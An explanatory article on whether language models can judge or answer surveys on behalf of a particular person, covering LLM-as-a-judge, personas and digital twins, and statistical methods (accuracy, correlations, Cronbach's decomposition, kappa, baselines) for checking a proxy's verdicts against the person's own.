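# Can a Language Model Judge on Behalf of a Particular Person?

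## What does it mean to judge on one person's behalf?

A proxy judge is a language model that gives a verdict in place of a particular person. A researcher might show the model two answers to a question, along with some facts about a retired teacher in Ohio, and ask which answer she would prefer. Survey researchers do much the same when they have a model fill in a questionnaire as she would. People who study proxies want to know how often the model's verdict differs from her own, and whether a model that agrees with her has picked up anything about her or has only guessed what most people, or most retired teachers, would say.

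A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue any text it receives with words likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies trained further, partly on people's ratings of their answers, to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

### One judge for everybody

At first, people rated those answers, which was slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied using a strong large language model (LLM) as the rater, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge". In one common form, pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. The researchers compared the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with thousands of human votes. GPT-4 and the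 humans agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. GPT-4 sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers switched places, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if GPT-4 picked the same answer both times.

*BiasScope* (2026) prints a typical prompt for such a judge. It contains the question, the two candidate answers and a request to decide which is more helpful or accurate, but nothing about the person who asked. A model that judges without information about any particular person is a generic judge.

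The omission hardly matters for an arithmetic question, but it does for much of what people ask an assistant. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large collections in which several people had rated each pair of answers, looking for pairs on which the raters had picked different winners. Leaving out pairs on which nobody felt strongly, they found such splits in 39% of one collection and 24% of the other. They sorted samples of the splits by hand and found that mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of them, and the length of the answers in 38% and 44%. One user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer went through the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other took 53 words and left the choice to the recipient's taste. Neither is wrong, and sensible people could prefer either.

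Zhang and colleagues then ran a generic judge on the same data. Ideally, it would have called the contested pairs ties. In the collection where raters split more often, it named a winner on 74% of the contested pairs and 73% of the pairs where the raters had agreed, so a reader could not have told from its verdicts which pairs were contested.

A more capable model would not resolve this disagreement, because these pairs have no single correct verdict. A model can, however, show where the disagreement comes from. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated perception (which answer is clearer, or more detailed) from prioritisation (how much clarity or detail counts towards the final choice). The researchers had 21 language models judge about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. After they excluded two models that were severely biased towards answers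 in one position, models that chose different winners still agreed about 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs that the researchers had picked largely because models disagreed about them. The raters agreed on individual qualities 93% of the time and on the winner 58% of the time. That is a small, hand-picked set. The models' agreement also dropped to 64% on factual accuracy, so perception is not always shared where it counts. Still, the division gives a fairly exact idea of what a person's judgement consists of. Cao and colleagues describe each judge's choices with the formula

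P(prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d records which answer has more of one quality, and each w is the weight this judge gives that quality. The constant b is a general leaning towards one side, and σ turns the total into a probability. Two people can agree on every d and still choose differently because their weights differ. A generic judge uses the same weights for everyone. To judge for a particular person, a model needs some way to determine that person's weights.

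### Putting a person into the prompt

The obvious way to have a model judge on one person's behalf is to give it a description of that person. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) studied this arrangement in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. The model receives a text about someone, called a persona, and infers which of two answers that person would choose, rather than which answer is better. A persona can range from an age and an occupation to the transcript of a long interview. One prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) gives the model a user's self-description and some answers the user has liked before, then instructs it to work out the user's preferences and judge new answers by them.

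That change makes it possible to check the verdict by asking the user. Dong and colleagues distinguish first-person evaluation, by the person the output is meant for, from third-person evaluation, by an outsider who has read a description of that person. A proxy judge is always an outsider, and the person's own judgement is the standard it has to meet. Often the description has little bearing on the question being judged, a problem Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. In their example, you can tell almost nothing about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. Even a long, accurate persona can have this problem.

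Survey researchers began using personas separately. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sample" for a set of simulated respondents, each produced by giving a model a persona. In this line of work, a persona is usually a few demographic facts such as age, race and party. No single respondent has to answer like a real individual, as long as the set as a whole answers like the public.

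A digital twin, by contrast, simulates one real individual using detailed data about them. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers used the term before language models existed, in physical design and manufacturing. The data can be as extensive as hundreds of survey answers per person, or the two hours of interview that Park and colleagues collected from each of about 1,000 people. *AI YOU Town* (2026) contrasts these simulations with demographic personas and with character personas, in which a model plays a fictional or public figure. A model can draw on what it learned in training to play a famous character, but nearly everything it uses to simulate a private person has to come from the persona.

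Not everyone uses these words so strictly. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes "digital twins" that researchers construct from demographic attributes alone, and in polling the term can mean almost any simulated respondent. The strict sense is worth keeping because, as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) explain in *Synthetic Personalities*, a researcher with twins of individuals can combine them into any group of interest, such as renters or women over sixty, and regroup them later. A persona that represents a whole group can't be separated into its members.

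A digital twin acts as a proxy judge when it compares two answers. But a proxy judge whose persona contains only three facts is not a digital twin, because although it targets one person, it has about as much information on that person as a silicon sample has on each of its members.

### The average, the spread and the person's own answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant what to do about a flatmate who never washes up. One reply is long and kind and suggests ways to raise the subject without hurting anybody. The other is two sentences long and amounts to "tell her tonight". Ruth and Carol each rate the pair on a scale from 1 (strongly prefers the blunt reply) to 7 (strongly prefers the kind one). Both are 41-year-old nurses in the same town, with the same schooling, income and politics. Ruth answers 6 because she likes to be handled gently, while Carol answers 2 because she can't stand padding.

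Here are their answers beside those of two imaginary simulations.

| | Ruth | Carol | Average | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulation that gives both the same answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Simulation that swaps their answers | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Both simulations reproduce the average, and the one that swaps the two women's answers also reproduces the spread. A researcher who looked only at the pooled results would find nothing wrong with that simulation, even though it is off by four points for each woman. The simulation that answers 4 for everybody is off by only two points for each, although it contains no information about either of them.

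A persona made of demographic facts would not help, because it would be identical for Ruth and Carol. If the model did produce a 6 and a 2, who got which would be random.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, give these distinctions a precise form. An item is one question, or one pair of outputs, that both the person and the model answer. The item mean is the average human answer to it, and a person's deviation is whatever is left over:

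person's answer = item mean + person's deviation

Ruth's deviation is +2 and Carol's is −2. Ahn and colleagues then define three levels of fidelity:

- **Item-mean fidelity**: for each item, the average of the predictions equals the average of the human answers.
- **Distributional fidelity**: the predictions also spread around that average as the human answers do, with the same shape.
- **Individual fidelity**: each person's predicted deviation also matches that person's own deviation.

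The swap in the table works for any number of people. Shuffling a perfect set of predictions for an item among the respondents leaves the average and the distribution unchanged, but matches predictions to the wrong people. Checking averages or distributions therefore cannot establish that a simulation captures individuals.

Most researchers who simulate respondents have not checked whether their predictions match individual people's answers. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents, 52 of which used such predictions empirically. By their criteria, 35 of the 52 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

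The gap between levels also appears in practice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people talk to four chat models and rank them, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o play each person and judge the same conversations. GPT-4o's overall scores for the four models correlated at 0.99 with the human scores, though a high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only four models. But it identified a participant's own favourite in 40% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

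### Who wants a proxy, and what for

One group is developers of personalised assistants, who want to know whether a system that adapts to its users pleases them. The direct way to find out is to recruit the users. For their human experiment, Kirk and colleagues went back to people who had given their preferences two years earlier and paid them £12 an hour for a session that took 52 minutes on average. Participants' pay came to roughly £5,500, not counting the work of finding them again. A simulated user is available immediately and as often as a developer likes. According to Kirk and colleagues, published studies typically use simulated users to test methods that learn a user's preferences from ratings.

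*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists other, similar uses. Accurately simulating individual raters could help audit evaluations and show whose views they under-represent. It could also support a separate reward model for each person. A reward model is the scoring program that steers a language model's training. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* describes how simulated people already supply some of the preferences and feedback used in that training. If a simulation is wrong about what people want, the mistake can end up in the trained model.

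Market and opinion researchers have a different problem: few people answer surveys. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Kinzinger and Hartmann add that conventional market research is slow and costly, and that some groups, such as senior executives, are especially hard to reach. These problems have attracted investment. The start-up Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 to build AI twins of consumers (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). By then, the pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its accuracy at 85 to 99%, but that figure means little unless we know which level of fidelity it measures.

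Established polling firms take different positions on simulated respondents. YouGov offers twins of its survey panel members and has real members verify the output. Ipsos is building panels of twins with a laboratory at Stanford University. Gallup is testing agents built on in-depth interviews with its panel, in the hope that they will "help deepen, not replace" its understanding of people. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation in Washington, keeps simulated respondents out of its published surveys, as Deane (2026) explained in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. Two days later, Pew published its own test of synthetic surveys, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in which Smith (2026) answered "Not really".

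A pollster can often use a simulation that misjudges individuals. If it is wrong about Ruth in one direction and about Carol in the other, the errors cancel and the published percentage is still right. Builders of agents that act for someone can't rely on errors canceling, because each time an agent books a hotel or turns down an invitation without asking, it has to choose the option its owner would have chosen.

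Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish personalised agents from personal agents. Personalised agents are tools that adapt to a user's preferences and carry out tasks. Personal agents also replicate the user's voice and reasoning in conversation. In their examples, a personal agent might answer the user's email without the recipients noticing the difference, go on thousands of simulated first dates for the user, or give advice to the user's grandchildren after the user has died.

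## How can a model's verdicts be checked against the person's own?

To test a proxy, researchers need answers from the person that the model has not seen. They usually give someone a long questionnaire, put most of the answers into the persona and hold the rest back. The model then answers the held-back questions as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins of 2,058 Americans this way. Each participant answered 500 questions over three sessions, and the researchers kept the answers to 88 of them out of the persona. In a fourth session, they asked those 88 questions again to see how consistently people answered.

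Comparing the two sets of answers is hard because several common scores are high even for a proxy that has no information about any particular person. Suppose Joan, Peter and Wen each rate from 0 to 100 how much they want examples, jokes and warnings in an assistant's replies.

| | Examples | Jokes | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Peter | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Wen | 90 | 10 | 40 |
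| Item mean | 80 | 20 | 50 |

### Distance from the person's answer

The usual score is accuracy, which measures how far the model's answers fall from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (average absolute difference ÷ range of the scale)

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give an example in which a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their digital twin answers 6. The difference is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

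A proxy could instead give Joan, Peter and Wen the same answers, the item means of 80, 20 and 50. It would miss Joan's answers by 10, 10 and 0 points, Peter's by 0, 0 and 10, and Wen's by 10 each. The errors total 60 points over nine answers, an average of 6.7, so the proxy's accuracy is 0.93.

Random guesses would score about 0.68 on the same nine answers, because a guess is rarely wrong by the full width of the scale. Random answers score similarly in real tests. They scored 0.629 in 19 new studies that Peng and colleagues ran on people from the Twin-2K-500 sample and their twins.

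Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) define accuracy more strictly in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They test simulations on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and count an answer as correct only if it is the exact option the person chose. Random guessing gets 35% on that test and 59% on Toubia and colleagues' test, so 70% accuracy is a much better result on the first than on the second.

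### Two different correlations

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Researchers can correlate the model's ratings with a single person's own ratings across items, which shows whether the model correctly predicts that Joan wants examples more than jokes. They can also correlate the two sets of ratings across people for a single item, which shows whether the model correctly predicts that Wen wants examples more than Joan does. Psychologists who study how people judge each other's personalities call the first profile accuracy and the second trait accuracy, as *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* explains.

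The proxy that predicts the mean answer to each item for everyone has a correlation of 1.00 with Joan's answers, 0.98 with Peter's and 0.99 with Wen's. These correlations are high because all three people want examples most and jokes least. The correlation across people is undefined for each item, since the proxy gives everyone the same answer. Peng and colleagues enter a zero in such cases.

Two more imaginary proxies make the difference clearer. One produces all nine correct answers but assigns them to the wrong people: Joan gets Peter's, Peter gets Wen's and Wen gets Joan's. The other matches every answer to the right person but reports it ten points too low.

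| | Accuracy | Correlation within each person | Correlation across people on each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item means for everyone | 0.93 | 0.98 to 1.00 | none |
| Right answers, wrong people | 0.87 | 0.94 to 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Right people, ten points too low | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy with information about every person scores lower on accuracy than the proxy with information about none of them. The correlations within each person are high for all three proxies. Only the correlation across people shows which proxy can distinguish between Joan, Peter and Wen.

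Something similar happened on Peng and colleagues' question about feeling a lack of control. When they replaced a demographic persona with a full survey record, the correlation across people rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The fuller persona improved the ordering of people but brought the answers only slightly closer to their own.

A reader therefore has to check which correlation a study reports. Peng and colleagues' correlation across people averaged 0.197 over all their outcomes. They point out that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations for their own simulations, but calculated them across questions. In the latest version of Park and colleagues' study, simulations built from demographics alone reach a correlation of 0.73 on five personality traits, but their average error is 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as giving everybody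 the sample's averages would produce.

Ahn and colleagues use a score that covers many items at once. They subtract the item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction, correlate what is left across all people and items, and square the result:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

The proxy that answers ten points too low scores 100% here, because a constant error does not affect a correlation. The one that mixes people up has a correlation of −0.5, so it scores 25%. Squaring removes the minus sign, so it helps to check the sign first.

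### Cronbach's four parts

Psychologists faced this problem when they studied empathy. A judge filled in a personality questionnaire the way they thought another person had, and researchers took the agreement between the two sets of answers as a measure of how well the judge understood people. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) examined these studies and showed that this one number mixed several abilities together. The analysis is better known from Cronbach's 1955 journal article.

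He worked with squared errors, which split neatly into four parts:

- Elevation is the gap between the judge's average prediction and people's average answer, over everything.
- Differential elevation is the error in judging whose answers run high or low overall.
- Stereotype accuracy is the error in judging which items people in general answer high or low.
- Differential accuracy is the error that remains, about how a particular person answers a particular item.

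All four measure error, so lower is better, even for the two with "accuracy" in their names. "Stereotype" here means the typical answer to each item and has nothing to do with a person's race, sex or age.

For the last part, Cronbach adjusted each answer for the person and the item:

adjusted answer = answer − person's average − item mean + overall average

Peter's answers average 53.3, the average answer about warnings is 50, and the overall average is also 50. His 60 for warnings becomes 60 − 53.3 − 50 + 50 = 6.7, so he wants warnings 6.7 points more than you would expect from his generally high answers and the popularity of warnings. Differential accuracy compares these adjusted answers with the judge's predictions, adjusted in the same way.

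This is how the average squared error of the three imaginary proxies divides up.

| Source of error | Item means for everyone | Right answers, wrong people | Right people, ten points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Differential elevation | 7.4 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | 59.3 | 177.8 | 0 |
| Total | 66.7 | 200 | 100 |

All of the item-mean proxy's error comes from the two parts that concern individuals, and none comes from the two that concern people in general. The proxy that answers too low has a larger total error, but adding ten points to its answers would fix it.

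Cronbach tried his method on eight job candidates at Cornell University who had interviewed one another and then predicted each other's reactions. Their predictions correlated 0.71 on average with the typical answers to the items, but the correlations measuring how well they told individuals apart were mostly low. He warned that eight people were too few to generalise from.

His critique and others like it were so effective that personality psychologists largely stopped studying accuracy for years. Later researchers returned to it with a simpler division. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* defines normative accuracy as seeing how a person resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy as seeing how they differ from the average. One way to estimate both is to fit this equation to a judge's predictions:

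prediction = constant + N × item mean + D × (person's answer − item mean)

N measures normative accuracy, and D measures distinctive accuracy. The item-mean proxy has N = 1 and D = 0, while the proxy that answers ten points too low has N = 1, D = 1 and a constant of −10.

High normative accuracy is easy to mistake for insight. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that a judge can describe a stranger fairly well from general knowledge of what people are like, because most people resemble the average person. The average personality profile is also flattering, so a judge who thinks well of everybody will agree with it.

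### How much should the predictions vary?

Another common check compares the spread of the proxy's answers to an item with the spread of people's answers. It uses the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers scatter around their average:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the proxy's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

A ratio below 1 means the simulated people are too alike. The item-mean proxy has a ratio of 0, and the proxy that mixes people up has a perfect ratio of 1.

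A ratio of 1 is not even the best target for an individual prediction. Cronbach worked out why. Call the spread of people's answers to an item s, the spread of the predictions p, and the correlation between them across people r. If the predictions have the right average, then

average squared error = s² + p² − 2rsp

This error is smallest when p = r × s, so a judge whose correlation is 0.4 should make predictions that vary only 0.4 times as much as people's answers. If its predictions vary as much as people's answers, the error is 2s²(1 − r), whereas predicting the item mean for everyone gives s². Such a judge therefore beats the item mean only if its correlation is above 0.5. A judge with a correlation of 0.2, about the average Peng and colleagues found, beats the item mean only if its predictions vary less than 0.4 times as much as people's answers.

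Cronbach argued that anyone judging people on weak evidence "should treat people as if they were very nearly alike". A teacher can usually tell which pupils are ahead in arithmetic and should give them different work. But a teacher who can't reliably tell which pupils have creative potential in art would do harm by treating them differently on a guess. For proxies, this creates a conflict between two goals. A researcher who wants a realistic crowd needs a spread ratio near 1, while a user who wants the fewest large mistakes about themselves may be better served by a proxy that stays close to the average.

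### Verdicts on pairs and rankings

A proxy judge often chooses between two answers instead of giving a number. The simplest score is then the share of pairs on which it makes the same choice as the person. Random guessing scores about 50%, but a simple rule can score higher without considering what the answers say. Suppose Joan prefers the longer answer in eight pairs out of ten. A proxy that always picks the longer answer agrees with her 80% of the time.

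Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, use it to compare people's repeated answers, and it works equally well for comparing a person with a proxy:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often Joan and the proxy each give each verdict. Joan picks the longer reply 80% of the time and the proxy picks it every time, so they would agree on 80% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. Their actual agreement is also 80%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.

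If the person ranks several answers, researchers can use Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair from the ranking and checks whether the proxy puts the two in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose Joan ranks four replies A, B, C, D and the proxy ranks them B, A, C, D. The proxy orders five of the six pairs as Joan does and reverses one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, fully reversed rankings −1, and random ones 0 on average.

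Neither kappa nor tau removes the influence of popular opinion. If D is full of mistakes and everyone ranks it last, a generic judge will get a respectable tau with every user. Researchers still have to compare the proxy with the ranking most people would give, separately for each person.

### How consistent is the person?

People don't always repeat their own answers. In Toubia and colleagues' study, the second set of answers matched the first with an accuracy of 81.72%, while the twins reached 71.72%. Many researchers divide one by the other:

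normalised accuracy = proxy's accuracy ÷ person's accuracy in reproducing their own answers

Dividing a raw accuracy of 0.72 by 0.82 gives 0.88. This does not mean that the twin captures 88% of the person or could replace 88% of the interviewing. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that predicting held-back answers does not establish how much human measurement a researcher can avoid.

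Dividing by people's own consistency also doesn't correct for how well a model could score without knowing anything about the person. Random answers scored 59.17% on Toubia and colleagues' test, a normalised accuracy of 0.72. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the digital twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, while predicting each item's mean for everyone reached 92.6%.

A fairer scale starts at the floor:

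share of the gap closed = (proxy − floor) ÷ (retest − floor)

Toubia and colleagues' twins close 56% of the gap between random answers and the ceiling ((71.7 − 59.2) ÷ (81.7 − 59.2)). The figure is negative if the item mean replaces random answers as the floor.

A proxy can predict a person's answer better than the person's own earlier answer does, because the earlier answer is partly due to chance. The person's consistency is therefore not a strict upper limit on the proxy's accuracy. If Peter is equally likely to answer 40, 50 or 60 each time he is asked a question, two of his answers will differ by 8.9 points on average, while a proxy that always answers 50 will miss by only 6.7.

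The true ceiling on a predictor's accuracy depends on how much of the variation in people's answers is stable. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item means from the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 and found a correlation of 0.612 between answers on the two occasions. If the chance variation on one occasion is independent of that on the other, this correlation equals the stable share of the variation. The highest de-meaned R² a predictor could reach, except by luck, would then be 61.2%.

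Park and colleagues correct for inconsistency with a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(person's retest correlation × model's repeat correlation)

The corrected figure estimates how well the two would agree if neither side's answers varied by chance. For survey questions with ordered answers, the correction raised the correlation for the best-informed simulations from 0.64 to 0.74. This figure should be compared with 1, because the formula already allows for people's inconsistency.

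The interval between the original and repeated answers also matters. People may remember what they said after a day, and may have changed their minds after two years. Park and colleagues waited two weeks, and Toubia and colleagues' participants repeated their answers after about four weeks. A longer gap lowers the retest score, which makes the proxy look better by comparison.

A model can also be too consistent. Chidichimo and colleagues repeat questions to both people and models, and count it as a fault when a model repeats its answers more reliably than people do. This matters for a simulated survey, where researchers also want to reproduce the variation in people's answers, but less for an agent booking a hotel, whose owner would probably be happy for it to apply their taste more consistently than they do.

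### What to compare a proxy with

A score means little on its own, so researchers run the same test on simpler predictors. Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| Control | What it means if the proxy does no better |
|---|---|
| Random answers | The model knows nothing useful about the questions or the people |
| Empty persona | The description adds nothing to what the model would say anyway |
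| Demographics only | The detailed record adds nothing to facts such as age and politics |
| Item mean | Knowing what other people answered would serve as well |
| The person's own most frequent label | The model has learned a habit, such as usually giving four stars |
| Another person's data | Any real person's record would help as much |
| Predictions reassigned to the wrong people | The predictions fit a stranger as well as the person |

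Peng and colleagues' results show how much the choice of control matters. Their twins, built from each person's full survey record, scored 0.748 on accuracy, far above the 0.629 for random answers but only slightly above the 0.734 for an empty persona and the 0.746 for a demographic one. The 0.002 difference between the twins and the demographic persona could be due to chance.

A model's answers can correlate slightly with people's even when it is given an empty persona, which contains no information about anyone. In the same study, the average correlation for the empty persona was 0.080. Some participants had seen different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the wording. To isolate the model's knowledge of the person, researchers have to compare people who saw the same version.

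The item mean is the hardest control for many proxies to beat, and some researchers consider it unfair. Ahn and colleagues report that another team left out baselines of this kind because they require human answers to the same questions the model is supposed to predict. Someone who already had those answers might not need a simulation. This objection is strong when choosing a method to use in practice, but weaker when testing whether a proxy captures an individual's views, since a proxy that does should beat a single number for everybody.

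In the example, the item means include the answers of the person being predicted, which raises the proxy's accuracy. If the proxy instead gives Joan the average of Peter's and Wen's answers, and does the same for the others, its accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.90. Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating each person's item means from the other participants only. With thousands of participants, excluding one person's answers makes almost no difference.

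Park and colleagues addressed the objection about unavailable data by taking the most common answers from the public 2022 edition of the General Social Survey, collected before their own study. Those answers matched 56.3% of participants' responses to the questions the two surveys shared. The most common answers in their own sample matched 59.3% on the full set of questions. Their best-informed simulations reached 72.8%, so a proxy can do better than the most common answers, at least on survey attitudes. A conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did about as well, at 72.6%.

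Once a model has seen a person's earlier verdicts, their most frequent label becomes an important baseline. If a reader rejects 80% of the articles an app suggests, a proxy can agree with them 80% of the time by rejecting everything. It would beat the item mean for that reader and would have learned that they reject most articles, but it couldn't find the articles they want.

Researchers can also give the model a stranger's past verdicts, to test whether the person's own verdicts help only by showing what the task looks like and what sort of answers people give. A stranger's verdicts would show that too. When every simulated person answers every question, researchers can make the same comparison without running the model again, by shuffling the finished predictions among the participants. They have to rerun the model with a stranger's record if each person judges different items, such as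 replies from their own conversations.

Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions in Peng and colleagues' data 10,000 times. De-meaned R² was 4.44% with each prediction matched to the right person and never exceeded 0.036% after shuffling, so the twins' predictions did contain information about the particular people they represented. They were still less accurate than the item mean, scoring 75.8 out of 100 against its 76.9. Shuffling can show that a proxy's predictions contain some information about a person, but comparing them with the item mean gives a better idea of whether they contain enough to be useful.

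### Questions the model has already met

A proxy may also do well because the test was in its training data. Many researchers test proxies with famous experiments, and language models are trained on text about those experiments and their results. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the preselected option. Their twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version the researchers designed. This is probably because the model recognised the classic version.

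Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on particular data, produces the same problem in a form that is easier to measure. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that another team had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. Its de-meaned R² was 7.57% on those studies and 0.73% on 40 others that the team had held back. A model without this training scored 1.50% and 1.77% on the same two sets, so the 170 studies were not easier to predict. Holding back a few questions from each study would not have revealed the problem, because the model would still have trained on the rest of the study.

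Which scores to distrust depends on the model's training data. Published articles mostly report averages, so having memorized them should help a model predict item means but do little to help it predict one person's deviations from them. Training on individual records could help with those deviations too. The Twin-2K-500 answers are public, so anyone can check the results, but newer models may have trained on them. New questions, or answers collected after the model's training ended, avoid the problem for a while.

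Outside knowledge can also make a proxy less accurate. Toubia and colleagues showed participants a high or a low number, then asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's guesses moved towards the number they had seen, but 98.8% of the digital twins gave the correct answer, 54, because the model's own knowledge still determined their answers.

The persona can also contain the answer. Peng and colleagues criticised Park and colleagues' original study because outsiders couldn't see how closely the interviews resembled the test questions. In the latest version, Park and colleagues report checking all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions, then removing 27 survey questions. For the personality test, they also removed every answer about the trait they were predicting.

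Participants had still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining survey questions in their interviews, and had given the model grounds to infer about four in ten more. Using these answers is legitimate, because a proxy is supposed to use what someone has said, but it means the score depends on which subjects the interview covered. Park and colleagues give the example of an interview about fashion, which would not be worth collecting to predict how someone exercises.

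## Can a model pick a person's preferred answer from a description of them?

The simplest proxy judge gets two answers and a few facts about a real person, and has to pick the answer that person picked. In 2024, Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command R+ and Meta's Llama 3 70B this way, using people from four existing datasets.

- PRISM holds conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with chatbots in 2023, along with each person's ratings of the replies. The judge saw two replies to someone's opening message and nine facts about them, such as age, country, education and religion.
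- OpinionQA comes from Pew's surveys of Americans. The researchers took 15 questions with two possible answers, and 200 respondents for each question. The descriptions included party and ideology.
- For the empathy task, people had read an upsetting news article and written a short essay about it. The judge saw two essays and had to work out which one the described person had written.
- The Reddit task also asked which of two texts the described person had written, this time using online posts.

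Guessing would score 50% on all four. GPT-4 did best on every task except Reddit, where Command R+ reached 96%.

| Task | GPT-4 with the description | Same task, no description |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.6% | not possible |
| PRISM | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathy | 59.1% | 49.8% |

(The paper labels the comparison in the last column as Command R+, but the scores it sets beside it are GPT-4's.)

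The Reddit score is high, but the task hardly involves preferences. Its creators wanted to measure how much a model can infer about an anonymous poster, so they chose posts that reveal personal details about their writers. For example, someone who remembers coming home from school to watch *Twin Peaks*, which aired from 1990 to 1991, can't be 25. In Dong and colleagues' illustration, the description mentions a love of outdoor activities, one text is about hiking and the other is about watching films indoors. A judge can get that right by matching the text to the description, without predicting anything the description leaves open.

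### How much the description adds

On PRISM, a judge with no information about the person picked the preferred reply 68.5% of the time, since it could still tell a good reply from a poor one. Adding the description raised accuracy by about four points. Dong and colleagues note that the gap in quality was often so wide that the preferred reply was obvious regardless of who was asking. They also dropped pairs that the person rated within ten points of each other, which removed many of the close comparisons.

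The description helped more on the other two tasks, raising accuracy by six points on OpinionQA and nine on the empathy task. That makes sense because neither survey answer is better written than the other, so a judge without a description has only its general sense of public opinion to go on. Even so, the judge was right only 59% of the time.

Dong and colleagues blame persona sparsity, meaning that the descriptions often had little bearing on the question. Ten facts about someone, including their political party, may be enough to predict their answer to a question about gun laws but useless for predicting which of two replies about grief they would prefer. Developers can't easily fix this by collecting more facts, because they would need to know which facts matter for questions nobody has asked yet.

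A poor score could also mean that the model reads descriptions badly. To check, the researchers gave 300 of the OpinionQA cases to 30 American crowd workers, with the same descriptions and instructions. Three workers judged each case, and their majority vote matched the real respondent 63.3% of the time. GPT-4 scored 62.3% on the same cases, a difference of three cases. Individual workers did slightly worse, at 59.6%.

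Two workers who read the same description agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. Dong and colleagues call this reasonably consistent, which seems generous because random choices between two options would agree half the time. If the descriptions had clearly indicated an answer, the workers should have agreed more often. But the workers were strangers with only a list of facts, and a spouse or an old friend might do better. A statistical model fitted to thousands of other people's answers might also predict more accurately from the same ten facts than the workers or GPT-4 did.

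### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Even if some descriptions are uninformative, a judge could still be useful by flagging them. Dong and colleagues asked each model to rate its certainty in its verdict from 1 to 100. They told the models to go above 80 only when the description gave direct and explicit evidence of the person's preference, and they used 80 as the cut-off for a confident verdict.

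| GPT-4's verdicts | Share of cases | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, confident | 12% | 91% |
| PRISM, the rest | 88% | 70% |
| OpinionQA, confident | 16% | 80% |
| OpinionQA, the rest | 84% | 60% |

These figures are as good as those for generic judges, but they cover few cases. On the empathy task, GPT-4 was confident about only four of roughly 500 cases.

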